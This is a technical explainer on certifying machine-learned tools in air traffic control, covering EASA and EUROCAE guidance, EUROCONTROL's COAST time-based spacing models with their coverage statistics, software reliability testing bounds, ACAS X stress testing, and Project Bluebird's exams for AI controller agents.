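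*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for formal verification at a few thousand neurons, because the time required can grow explosively with network size. This is fair as a worst case but too pessimistic as a general limit, given the networks in the competition. The difficulty also depends on how much of the input space a proof has to cover. One set of benchmarks required proof of safety across an entire range of states, for networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another used image networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but considered camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

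A climb predictor with a dozen inputs and a few thousand weights is a reasonable candidate for formal verification. The aerospace company Collins contributed a benchmark with networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Verifiers check that the output stays in the expected range, changes little under noise, and moves in the right direction when an input changes. A developer could try to prove similar properties of the climb predictor, such as that a heavier aircraft never gets a higher predicted climb rate when everything else stays the same. The developer could not prove that the predictions are accurate, because no formula gives the correct climb rate for every flight.

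Verification tools can also give wrong results. Under the stricter of two scoring methods, the competition's second-placed tool gave five results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A developer who relies on a proof therefore has to check the tool and make sure the result applies to the operational hardware.

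### Results from the MLEAP project

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet the agency's objectives. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project and published its final report in May 2024. The consortium tried methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, inspection of aircraft for damage, and ACAS Xu.

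The consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect how complete and representative data is, but found no tool that measured any of them in isolation. The available methods gave useful hints about tabular and image data, though experts had to interpret the results. The experiments on speech data produced nothing helpful, which is a significant gap for providers because much of the information in air traffic control is spoken.

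Generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. The consortium also warned against relying on a single accuracy figure. If a damage detector is 95% accurate, the system's safety depends on which 5% of cases it gets wrong and whether something else catches those errors.

Most robustness proofs covered only small regions around particular inputs, although broader proofs were possible for models with few input variables. The consortium recommended combining methods. The table summarizes its assessment of the methods.

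| What developers want to check | Trials and expert judgement | Statistical testing | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Systematic error (bias) and variance | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Behaviour in corner cases | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Useful alongside statistics |
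| Which states the system can reach | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Large models or domains | Needs human effort | Possible by sampling | Possible for small regions |

This suggests verifying a climb predictor with statistical tests across the whole domain, proofs of a few important properties, and trials with controllers to find problems the developers did not anticipate.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

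EASA's concept paper sets objectives but is not an industry standard. The European standards body EUROCAE and its US-based counterpart SAE International have been working on one since 2019, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. It covers both aircraft and air traffic systems and follows the same W-shaped process. Existing standards still apply to ordinary software, and the new one adds a layer for the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the data processing they need.

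SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the August 2025 draft, describes a first issue limited to models that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen in service. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment calls for an assurance level higher than airborne Level C, AL 3 or SWAL 2. A planning tool at SWAL 2 or SWAL 3 would qualify, but one whose errors could also defeat the safety nets might need SWAL 1, which is too high. The draft pairs SWAL 2 with AL 3, although they rank differently on their own scales.

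The first issue of the standard does not cover information security or human factors, so a provider that follows it will still need separate evidence that the tool resists tampering and that controllers can work with it safely. The first issue also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but the committee plans to cover this in a second issue.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, and was then aiming to publish in June 2026. The target date has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists ED-324 as a draft. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and worked use cases by the end of June 2027. Until the final text appears, developers who follow the draft may have to redo some of their work.

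Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries that the standard may not be ready in time for its rulemaking, while the FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the statistical confidence in its output.

A case study by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, gives the FAA's view some support. They built a system that identifies aircraft lights from their electrical behaviour, and they met key objectives in EASA's concept paper. They then applied an FAA-supported method in which developers argue directly that a system does what its users need and has no harmful extra behaviour. This exposed several weaknesses in the case for the learned component.

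## A worked example: spacing aircraft on final approach

EUROCONTROL has applied many of these methods to software that shows controllers how closely each aircraft may follow the one ahead on final approach. Its COAST service (Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool) trains machine-learned components on an airport's flight and weather records for use in that airport's spacing tool. EASA's 2024 concept paper uses COAST as a worked example. The developers, De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, describe the models in more detail in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*. All distances below are in nautical miles.

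### Why a headwind allows shorter distances

Controllers traditionally separate landing aircraft by distance. An aircraft flying into a headwind moves more slowly over the ground, so the same distance takes longer and fewer aircraft land each hour. *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation* (Llobet Lopez, 2021) gives an example in which 5 miles takes 122 seconds in a light wind and 141 seconds in a strong one. These times correspond to ground speeds of about 148 and 128 knots. If every pair of aircraft were 5 miles apart, the runway would handle about 29.5 landings an hour in the light wind and 25.5 in the strong one.

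Time-based separation keeps the time between aircraft constant and lets the distance shrink. At 128 knots an aircraft covers 4.33 miles in 122 seconds, so the follower could come almost 0.7 miles closer. Llobet Lopez's slides show 4.6 miles, a more cautious spacing than this constant-speed calculation gives.

The follower then meets a younger wake than before, because a headwind carries the leader's wake back towards it. Relative to the air, both aircraft still fly at about 148 knots, so a follower 5 miles behind meets a wake that is 122 seconds old in either wind. At 4.33 miles the wake is only about 106 seconds old. Time-based separation is therefore safe only if wakes fade or drift away sooner in strong winds. They generally do, because strong winds bring more turbulence, but measurements are needed to confirm this. Researchers used wake-measuring equipment to analyse the approaches of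 more than 100,000 aircraft, according to *CAPACITY GAINS WITH TIME-BASED ARRIVALS* from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that runs European air traffic research.

### The two markers on the screen

The tool draws two chevrons behind the leading aircraft on the controller's display. The final target distance, red in Llobet Lopez's slides, shows how close the follower may be when the leader crosses the threshold, where the landing runway begins. The initial target distance, in black, lies farther back and applies before the leader slows to its landing speed.

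Controllers need the second marker because the gap shrinks during the approach, as the leader slows down before the follower does. Suppose an Airbus A340 flies its last 4 miles at 135 knots while the A319 behind it is still flying at 160 (the speeds come from the same slides). The A340 takes about 107 seconds to reach the threshold, and in that time the gap shrinks by 0.7 miles. A controller who wants 5 miles at the threshold therefore has to start with about 5.7. Controllers used to judge the extra distance from experience, but a function called optimised runway delivery now predicts it.

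EASA places the final marker at AI Level 1A because controllers used to take the minimum distance from a table and now take it from the tool. The initial marker is new to controllers, and they are not trained to work it out themselves, so it and the tool as a whole count as Level 1B. Controllers may leave more or less room than the initial marker suggests, provided they respect the final one.

The reasoning about the final marker is a little too optimistic. A controller can remember that a certain pair of aircraft needs 5 miles between them, but has no easy way to tell whether 4.4 miles is right for this afternoon's wind.

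The tool also depends on having the correct landing order. If a small aircraft takes the place of a larger one, a marker calculated for the larger one may be too close. Cappellazzo's EUROCONTROL presentation, *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions*, includes a sequence alert among the tool's safety functions, along with a speed alert and a warning that the following aircraft is catching up.

### Hazards and safety criteria

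EUROCONTROL has prepared a generic safety assessment, and each provider must then do its own for the local airport. The generic assessment identifies three hazards. An aircraft may meet a stronger wake than it would have under fixed distances. It may reach the runway before the aircraft ahead has left it. It may also come closer to the aircraft ahead in the air than the radar minimum allows.

EUROCONTROL derives nine safety criteria from these hazards, and EASA lists them in full. Each criterion requires that the probability of an unwanted event per approach be no higher with time-based spacing than with fixed distances.

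| Hazard | Event that must not become more likely |
|---|---|
| Wake encounter | An encounter of a given severity when a pair is exactly at the minimum, in any applicable headwind |
| Wake encounter | Spacing far below the minimum with an active wake ahead |
| Wake encounter | Too little wake spacing that nobody is managing, with the tool in a suitable mode |
| Wake encounter | The same, because of a wrong choice of mode or a bad change between modes |
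| Wake encounter | An imminent loss of wake spacing |
| Mid-air collision | A spacing conflict caused by a crew or an aircraft |
| Mid-air collision | An imminent collision |
| Mid-air collision | An imminent loss of radar separation |
| Runway collision | A runway conflict caused by conflicting clearances |

All nine criteria are relative, and they are also proxies. Developers cannot count wake encounters in a simulation of past landings, so they turn the first criterion into a requirement on the time between landings, which they can measure. The machine-learned components must meet that requirement, but inferring wake strength from the time between landings depends on separate research.

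EASA expects the tool to need SWAL 3, subject to the provider's own assessment and the agreement of its authority.

### From flying time to a marker

The first step is to predict how long the follower will take to fly the end of the approach. De Petris and colleagues use a set of linear models, each for a different distance from the threshold, such as 2 kilometres. They fit the models to radar tracks, flight data and weather records using ElasticNet, which penalises large weights and so reduces how much the models rely on chance patterns.

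This gives the average behaviour, but many flights will be faster than average and arrive too soon. A second group of models, the buffer models, predicts how much distance to add. These use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. If the acceptable error rate is 2%, the target is a margin large enough for 98% of flights. De Petris and colleagues use separate models for the average and the margin, rather than one model for both, so that engineers can see whether a long distance comes from the expected speed or from uncertainty about it.

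The buffer models need something to aim at. For each aircraft type, analysts look at light-wind days and find the times between landings that the fixed wake distances produce. They record the median, the 10th percentile (10% of the times are shorter) and the 1st percentile. The tool works out a distance for each of these three reference times, and another for runway occupancy, which is how long the leader needs to land and clear the runway. If *r* is the radar minimum, *o* the runway-occupancy distance, *w* the fixed wake distance, and *t*₅₀, *t*₁₀ and *t*₁ the three time-based distances, then

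final marker = max(*r*, *o*, min(*w*, max(*t*₅₀, *t*₁₀, *t*₁))).

The largest of the three time-based distances satisfies all three references. The tool caps this distance at the fixed wake distance, so it never requires more wake spacing than the existing rules do. With a tailwind, for example, the time-based distance could be longer than the fixed one, and the pair would keep its current spacing. The tool can still place the marker farther back to meet the radar minimum or allow for runway occupancy.

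In this example, an Airbus A320 follows an A380. The pair needs 5 miles of separation, according to the table of pairwise minima that Cappellazzo reproduces. The radar minimum is 2.5 miles. In the strong wind, taken from Llobet Lopez's example, the A320 needs 141 seconds to fly 5 miles. The shorter reference times, the runway occupancy time and the buffers are invented.

| Constraint | Required time | Distance at average speed | Buffer | Result |
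|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 122 s | 4.33 | 0.02 | 4.35 |
| 10th percentile | 115 s | 4.08 | 0.29 | 4.37 |
| 1st percentile | 110 s | 3.90 | 0.53 | 4.43 |
| Runway occupancy | 70 s | 2.48 | 0.35 | 2.83 |

The 1st percentile gives the longest time-based distance, 4.43 miles, because flying times vary more in the strong wind and the unusually fast flights need a large buffer. This is less than the fixed 5 miles but more than 2.5 and 2.83 miles, so the marker goes 4.43 miles behind the A380. The A320 then crosses the threshold an average of 125 seconds after the A380, instead of 141.

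If the leader were a Boeing 767, the fixed wake distance for an A320 would be only 2.5 miles. Runway occupancy time, if unchanged, would then set the limit, and the marker would be at 2.83 miles.

### The 50%, 10% and 1% tests

Developers test the markers on recorded pairs of landings by calculating how much time would have separated each pair if the following aircraft had been exactly on its marker. At most 50% of these times may fall below the reference median, at most 10% below the reference 10th percentile, and at most 1% below the reference 1st percentile.

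Together, the three limits keep the lower half of the spacing distribution roughly where it was. A limit on the median alone would permit erratic spacing as long as the long and short gaps balanced, and a limit on only the shortest 1% would let ordinary pairs move closer together than they are now.

EASA requires the markers to pass testing on subsets of the test set as well as the whole. The subsets include groupings by the wake categories of the leading and following aircraft, by surface headwind and crosswind, and by the most common types of following aircraft. Otherwise, good results for the many jets could conceal bad ones for a few turboprops.

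The 1% limit allows the same share of short gaps as the fixed distances do in light winds. At an airport with 600 landings a day, six could fall below the 1st-percentile time if every aircraft were exactly on the marker, but controllers usually leave some margin. A more serious weakness than the size of the limit is that the tests count short gaps without measuring how short they are, so a landing 1 second below the reference counts the same as one 40 seconds below it.

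Another requirement partly makes up for this. Developers must compare the learned markers with those from a physics-based model and investigate the cases that differ most. The two sets of results must also agree statistically, but EASA's text gives no threshold, only the note "the real criteria should be defined here". A provider using COAST would have to choose the threshold and defend it.

De Petris and colleagues extend the comparison to artificial inputs, including very rare combinations of aircraft, runway and wind. Their comparison model is simpler and uses only aircraft type and wind. They expect the learned models to give smaller buffers than this model in common situations, where they have been trained on many flights. In rare situations, they expect the full COAST calculation to be more cautious.

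### Coverage functions

No airport has enough recorded landings to prove the learned models safe for every combination of inputs. COAST therefore uses them only where past landings support them. A coverage function records whether the models have met all the limits for a given group of landings, such as those by one airline or on one runway.

To build these functions, developers sort landings held out of training into groups. EASA lists groupings by surface wind, runway, the following aircraft's type and its airline, and one combination of spacing constraints, wake category and headwind. A group counts as covered if its observed error rate is below the target and the upper end of the confidence interval exceeds the target by no more than a small tolerance. Experts choose the features, so a factor they overlook gets no coverage function.

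When a new pair of aircraft approaches, the tool looks up the groups that pair belongs to. De Petris and colleagues require that both flights, the runway, and the combination of wake categories and wind be covered. If any is not covered, the tool switches to a conservative model for that pair.

The conservative model predicts the flying time from the average airspeed of that aircraft type and the expected headwind. For types too rare to have a useful average, it assumes the worst-case behaviour in their wake category. It then adds a buffer from the upper end of those in the training data. The resulting gaps are wider than necessary, but the airport loses little capacity because uncovered pairs are rare.

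This fallback still depends on past data and can place aircraft closer together than the fixed wake distance, so it needs testing too. De Petris and colleagues describe a related tool with a simpler fallback. The tool reduces wake minima when it predicts that the wake will have gone, but if its models lack enough data for the wind conditions, controllers go back to the fixed distances.

### How many landings are enough

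Suppose developers have 2,000 test landings for an aircraft type, and 14 of them fall below the 1st-percentile time. The observed rate of 0.7% is under 1%, but that could be chance. The upper 95% bound is the true rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing 14 or fewer such landings.

| Test landings | Below the 1st-percentile time | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
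| 2,000 | 14 | 0.70% | 1.09% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 0.70% | 0.85% |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 1.00% |

With 10,000 landings, the type passes. With 2,000, the result depends on the tolerance, for which EASA gives no figure. A tolerance of 0.05 percentage points would exclude the type, and one of 0.1 would just admit it. A provider should set the tolerance before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to choose one that admits a popular aircraft.

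The last row shows the smallest group that can pass when no failures are allowed. An aircraft type with fewer than 299 test landings cannot qualify even if all of them were fine, so its flights use the conservative model.

Running this test on many groups can let some pass by chance when they should fail. If 100 groups all had true error rates just above the limit, about five would pass. Developers can catch some of these when they check the complete calculation on another set of landings.

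De Petris and colleagues recommend four separate data sets, one each for the flying-time models, the buffer models, the coverage functions (together with the conservative model) and the final check. The spacing tool they describe uses three, because the flying-time and buffer models share one. If a flying-time model fits that shared set too closely, its errors look smaller than they will be on new flights, and the buffers come out too small. The coverage functions should detect this and reject the affected groups, but the tool would then use the learned models less often.

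### Results at airports

Heathrow has used time-based separation since March 2015. Its tool, Intelligent Approach, comes from NATS and the technology company Leidos. Toronto Pearson, Amsterdam Schiphol and Gatwick have since adopted it, and in May 2025 NATS announced a contract for three Saudi airports. Cappellazzo also lists plans or interest at Vienna, Dublin, Paris Charles de Gaulle and several other European airports.

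NATS's *Intelligent Approach customers gather for Amsterdam summit* (2023) describes a calculation that uses aircraft size, aircraft type and live wind measurements sent down from each aircraft. COAST's learned models are a separate development. De Petris and colleagues tested their framework with data from three unnamed major European airports, and Cappellazzo lists airports with time-based separation but does not identify any that uses the learned models. The operational results below are therefore evidence for time-based spacing in general, and only indirectly for COAST.

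NATS's *The history of time based separation (TBS)* (2025) reports that in the first year of time-based separation at Heathrow, delays due to headwinds fell by 62% and an average of 2.9 more aircraft landed per hour on days with strong winds. It puts the average gain since 2015 at two landings an hour in all winds, with gains of up to four in strong headwinds. The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives a similar maximum of 4.2.

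NATS reports three to six more aircraft per hour on each runway at Schiphol, where the tool went live in January 2023. Schiphol's *LVNL innovates* (2023) gives the same range but only for strong winds. That is more plausible as an effect of time-based separation, which has little benefit on calm days. LVNL's *Lower noise levels and better landing capacity during high winds at Schiphol* explains that LVNL, the Dutch provider, also introduced new wake categories with the tool, so some of the gain may come from those.

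In December 2024, Heathrow began setting wake distances for individual pairs of aircraft types instead of broad categories. NATS's *From Pairwise to Curved Approach* (2025) compares January to May 2025 with the same months of 2024. The average landing rate between 6 and 10 a.m. rose from 39.32 to 40.57 aircraft an hour, and the average delay per arrival fell from 5.55 to 4.46 minutes. The comparison does not separate the effect of the new distances from differences in weather or traffic between the two years.

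De Petris and colleagues estimate that COAST could increase landings by up to 5% in light winds at busy times, and by more in stronger winds. Part of this gain comes from having markers at all, so a provider that already has a spacing tool should expect a smaller gain.

The safety results are harder to judge than the capacity results. NATS says reported wake encounters and go-arounds (abandoned landings) did not increase in Heathrow's first year with the new spacing. That is reassuring about go-arounds, which are fairly common, but less so about wake encounters, because those severe enough to report are rarer. If an airport had ten wake encounters in the year before a change and ten in the year after, the true rate could still have doubled. Pilots may also report more or fewer once they know the spacing has changed.

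### Rare combinations and changes in flying

COAST's coverage functions mostly check one feature at a time. This treats the features as acting independently, an assumption that De Petris and colleagues admit is strong and usually unrealistic. In their example, an airline flies one aircraft type that the models predict well and another that they predict badly. The bad predictions for the second type make the whole airline uncovered, so the tool is needlessly cautious with the first.

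The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose an airline and an aircraft type each have 10,000 test landings, 50 of them with gaps that are too short. Both groups have an error rate of 0.5% and an upper bound of about 0.63%, so both pass. But 100 landings belong to both groups, and ten of those may have gaps that are too short. The error rate for this airline's aircraft of this type would then be 10%, ten times the limit, and the tool would still use the learned models for them. A coverage function for each combination of airline and type would detect the problem if it had enough landings, but many combinations would have fewer than 299.

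Cramet (2024), in *AI for the Aviation Network*, describes having to retrain COAST's models at each airport as a constraint. A small airport may take years to record enough landings by its less common aircraft.

An airline can also change how it flies after the tests are done. In the example of the A320 behind the A380, if flying times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6.4 seconds, about 1% of flights spaced at 4.43 miles arrive less than 110 seconds after the leader. If the airline's A320s then start flying the final miles 5 knots faster, the average time falls from 125 to 120 seconds. About 6% of flights now arrive within 110 seconds, 21% within 115 and 61% within 122, so the markers fail all three tests.

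The coverage function would still show the airline as covered, because the function is based on landings from before the change. De Petris and colleagues leave live monitoring out of their framework, so the provider needs its own way to detect that the airline's aircraft have started arriving early.

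## Testing the complete system before it is used

COAST's developers tested its markers by calculating what would have happened to recorded landings, so no controller saw the markers and no pilot changed speed because of them. Before using a tool on live traffic, a provider has to test the software together with the displays, data feeds and people who will work with it. Providers can do this in steps, each more realistic than the last but also riskier or more expensive per hour.

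### From recorded traffic to live operation

The table applies the steps to the planning tool from the earlier example, which lists conflicts expected in the next 15 minutes.

| Step | What happens | Problems it can find | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The tool runs on recorded traffic | Crashes, data errors, poor predictions for real flights | How traffic would change if controllers used the list |
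| Fast-time simulation | Simulated aircraft and controllers run faster than real time | Bad results in unusual mixes of traffic, wind and equipment failure | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Simulation with controllers | Controllers handle simulated traffic at normal speed | Confusing displays, high workload, slow software | Rare events, and habits that take months to form |
| Shadow running | The tool runs on live data but cannot affect traffic | Late or missing data, traffic unlike the training data | How controllers and pilots react to the tool |
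| Limited operation | Controllers use the tool at certain times or places | Effects on real traffic and working methods | Rare failures, and conditions outside the limits |

Replay results are hard to interpret because the recorded traffic includes the effects of controllers' instructions. Suppose the tool predicts that a climbing jet will pass 3 miles from another aircraft, and the recording shows that they passed 8 miles apart. The prediction may have been wrong, or a controller may have seen the conflict and turned the jet. Analysts have to find any instruction the controller gave and calculate where the jet would have gone without it. That calculation requires a model of the aircraft's flight, so a test on real data still depends partly on simulation.

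Tests with controllers are too short to show rare failures. If 12 controllers each work ten one-hour exercises, the provider gets 120 hours of data. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours has only about a 1% chance of appearing in that time, so experimenters have to plant such faults.

Shadow running suits a tool that only makes predictions, because the provider can compare each prediction with what happens next. It is less informative for software that gives instructions. If the software would have turned an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, the provider cannot tell from the live traffic whether the software's plan would have worked.

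The provider has to choose where to begin limited operation. A quiet sector limits the harm from an early failure but produces few difficult cases, while a busy site provides evidence faster but exposes more flights to early mistakes. In September 2026 the FAA aimed to launch a new AI-based tool in Washington, DC, one of the busiest US air corridors, according to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI*.

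### How many hours without a failure

If failures occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that a system fails less than once in 10 million hours, a provider therefore needs about 30 million hours without a failure. One installation running day and night would take 3,400 years, and a hundred would take 34 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. Repairing the fault then creates a new version, and the earlier hours count towards it only if the developers can show that the repair changed nothing else that matters.

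In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out the problem and rejected two apparent ways around it. The first is to extrapolate from the lengthening intervals between failures as developers remove faults, but this still takes far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that correct versions can outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

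The weak point is the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs were difficult for all the programmers. Butler and Finelli concluded that a provider would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same target.

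Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if all failure rates seem equally likely at the start, and a program then runs for *n* hours without a failure, the probability of another *m* hours without a failure is *n*/(*n* + *m*). A million failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of another million, and 99% confidence in the next million requires 99 million failure-free hours. They accepted that other kinds of evidence help, but thought that even the combined evidence fell short of the most demanding targets.

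### What other evidence can contribute

One reply is that engineers usually have some opinion of a program before they test it. Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way to combine earlier evidence with testing. Suppose that inspections and proofs justify 90% confidence that a program contains no dangerous fault. After a million hours without a failure, its expected failure rate is at most about 4 in 100 million per hour, however often a fault, if present, would cause failures. Without the earlier evidence, the calculation in the previous paragraph gives an expected rate of 1 in a million per hour, 25 times as high.

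The 90% figure has to be justified, which is hard for a learned climb predictor because its developers know that it is sometimes wrong. The argument works better for a simple, rule-based checker that examines the predictor's output. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how to combine the two. If the learned component fails dangerously in one hour in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the checker contains any fault, the chance that both fail in a given hour is at most 1 in a million. The two need not fail independently, but the doubts about them must be unrelated, and one misunderstood requirement could affect both.

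Controllers and safety nets can also lower the reliability required of the software, because they catch some of its failures. In the earlier example, the planning tool could therefore hide up to one conflict per 10,000 flight hours, and 30,000 flight hours without a hidden conflict would demonstrate that it met this limit. Butler and Finelli's objection still applies, since the provider must find out how often the software and the controller fail together. But a provider can measure a probability of about 1 in 100 in a simulator, which it cannot do for 1 in 10 million.

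### ACAS X in simulated encounters

ACAS X is a family of airborne collision avoidance systems that the FAA developed to succeed TCAS, which airliners have carried for decades. Its developers used several of these kinds of evidence together.

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote. For ACAS X, the developers instead described how aircraft tend to move, assigned costs to bad outcomes, and had a computer work out the best instruction for each situation. A collision has a very high cost, while an unnecessary alert or a change from "climb" to "descend" has a lower one. If *C*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of instruction *a* in situation *s*, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that situation *s*′ follows, the lowest expected total cost is

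*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)].

The computer solves this equation before the system flies and stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft, looks up the expected cost of each instruction and chooses the one with the lowest. The table has millions of entries, so nobody can review it line by line. If the costs or probabilities are wrong, the system will choose the wrong instruction even when it follows the table correctly.

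To test the system, analysts need many more close encounters than real traffic provides. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used radar records to build encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft climb, turn and change speed when they come near each other. A computer draws encounters from the model and runs each one twice, with and without the avoidance system. Analysts count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and calculate

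risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability without it.

Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without the system and 300 with it. The risk ratio is 0.15. Suppose also that the system failed to prevent 250 of the 300 and caused the other 50 by sending a pilot towards an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Analysts should report the two counts separately, because a system with a low risk ratio can still have a serious fault in its logic.

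The ratio also depends on assumptions about pilots. If one pilot in five ignores the instruction and is then no safer than without the system, the ratio in the example rises from 0.15 to 0.32. Testing a million more encounters in which every pilot obeys would not reveal this increase.

### Proofs and searches for likely failures

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out the geometric conditions under which an instruction is safe and proved the result with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. They then compared these conditions with the instructions in the version of ACAS X under development and found cases where the two conflicted. They studied the decision logic itself, not the neural networks that imitate the tables in the drone version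 of ACAS X.

The proof holds only under strict assumptions about, for example, how soon and how hard the pilot responds. A conflict between the proof and the table also needs interpretation, because there may be no safe instruction left by that stage.

Random simulation spends most of its runs on encounters in which nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely ways to make a system fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it as a loop. A search program chooses disturbances, and the simulator applies them and advances by one step. The simulator then returns how likely those disturbances were and whether a failure occurred. The program uses reinforcement learning to improve its choices over many runs, and it does not need access to the simulator's internal workings.

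In the usual scoring scheme, each step adds the logarithm of its probability to the score, so unlikely disturbances lower the score more. A run that ends without a failure also loses points according to how far the aircraft were from a near collision. This penalty guides the search towards failures before it has found any. For example, a late pilot response (probability 0.1), an unexpected levelling-off (0.2) and a large altitude error (0.1) might together cause a near collision. The probability of all three is 0.002 if they are independent. Another near collision might need only one event with a probability of 0.0001. The first sequence scores higher because it is 20 times as likely, even though it contains more events.

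*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers used the method on a prototype of ACAS X and found several categories of near collision, which they reported to the developers. They also searched for cases that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS, and the results made them more confident that the new system would be safer. The work became part of the certification case that led RTCA, the US standards body, to accept ACAS X.

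The same technique could test a climb predictor. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies it to the onboard software that predicts an aircraft's path, using a score that reflects both an error's severity and its likelihood. A provider could use it to search for ordinary combinations of weight, wind and speed that make the planning tool miss a conflict.

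A search of this kind finds failures but does not measure how often they happen. If it finds none, the system may be safe, or the search may have been too short. The search also relies on the simulator's probabilities to determine which failures are likely. If the encounter model makes late pilot responses too rare, the search will underestimate how likely the failures they cause are.

### Project Bluebird's digital twin

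ACAS X mostly deals with two aircraft for less than a minute, while a controller may handle a dozen or more for hours, and decisions about one aircraft affect the others. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents that do the controller's job in simulation, along with a way to test them.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that is a digital twin of the high-level airspace handled by the London Area Control Centre. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, as well as flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather. A researcher can choose one of the centre's 32 basic sectors and give an agent control of it. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. When one enters the chosen sector, the twin starts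 to simulate its flight so that the aircraft can respond to the agent's instructions.

In the twin, two Boeing 737s can climb or descend differently. The twin combines EUROCONTROL's physics-based aircraft model with a statistical model of the variation in recorded flights, and generates a plausible path for each aircraft. The agent receives a wind forecast but not the wind that actually moves the aircraft. Without such uncertainty, an agent could memorise the exact paths in its training exercises and then perform badly with real traffic.

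Pepper and colleagues report that the twin runs at about 50 times real-time speed for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest exercises. Its automatic measures include losses of separation, fuel use and the number of instructions, but the researchers do not think these are enough to judge how well an agent controls traffic. Qualified controllers can therefore watch an agent on a realistic display, inspect its plans if it provides them and take over individual aircraft.

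### Examining agents like trainee controllers

New NATS controllers practise on about 30 simulator exercises during a five-month basic course. Bluebird's researchers recreated these exercises in the twin for the agents to practise on, but kept the final exam exercises hidden from the agents. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* explains that an agent then takes three half-hour exams. Instructors write a report on each exam, and a certified assessor considers the reports together. The agent passes only if it is satisfactory in every area examined. The exams do not cover radio communication or human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

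Two agents have published results. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet the safety constraints.

| Agent and exam date | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

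Hawk improved because the assessors gave reasons as well as grades. In January, several aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, and Hawk's planning was short-term. The developers changed its rules so that it would find conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed level.

Falcon failed on safety in its exams even though it never let two aircraft come closer than the minimum. Trainees learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes, but Falcon sometimes relied on predictions coming true. Hawk also kept its aircraft far enough apart, but an assessor recorded six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. Both agents would have received full marks on a test that counted only losses of separation.

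Falcon's record of no losses of separation in 1.5 hours is also very weak statistical evidence, because the upper bound of 3/*n* is two losses per hour. Human trainees take equally short exams, but examiners have long experience of how people who pass go on to perform, and much more training follows. Nobody has that experience with AI agents. An agent that handles one crossing conflict well may fail on a slightly different one that any trainee would find just as easy.

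Examiners do not fully agree with each other. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 recordings, some of human trainees and some of agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is well above chance, but one strict or lenient examiner could still affect a grade. The instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring people, which suggests that the exam suits both.

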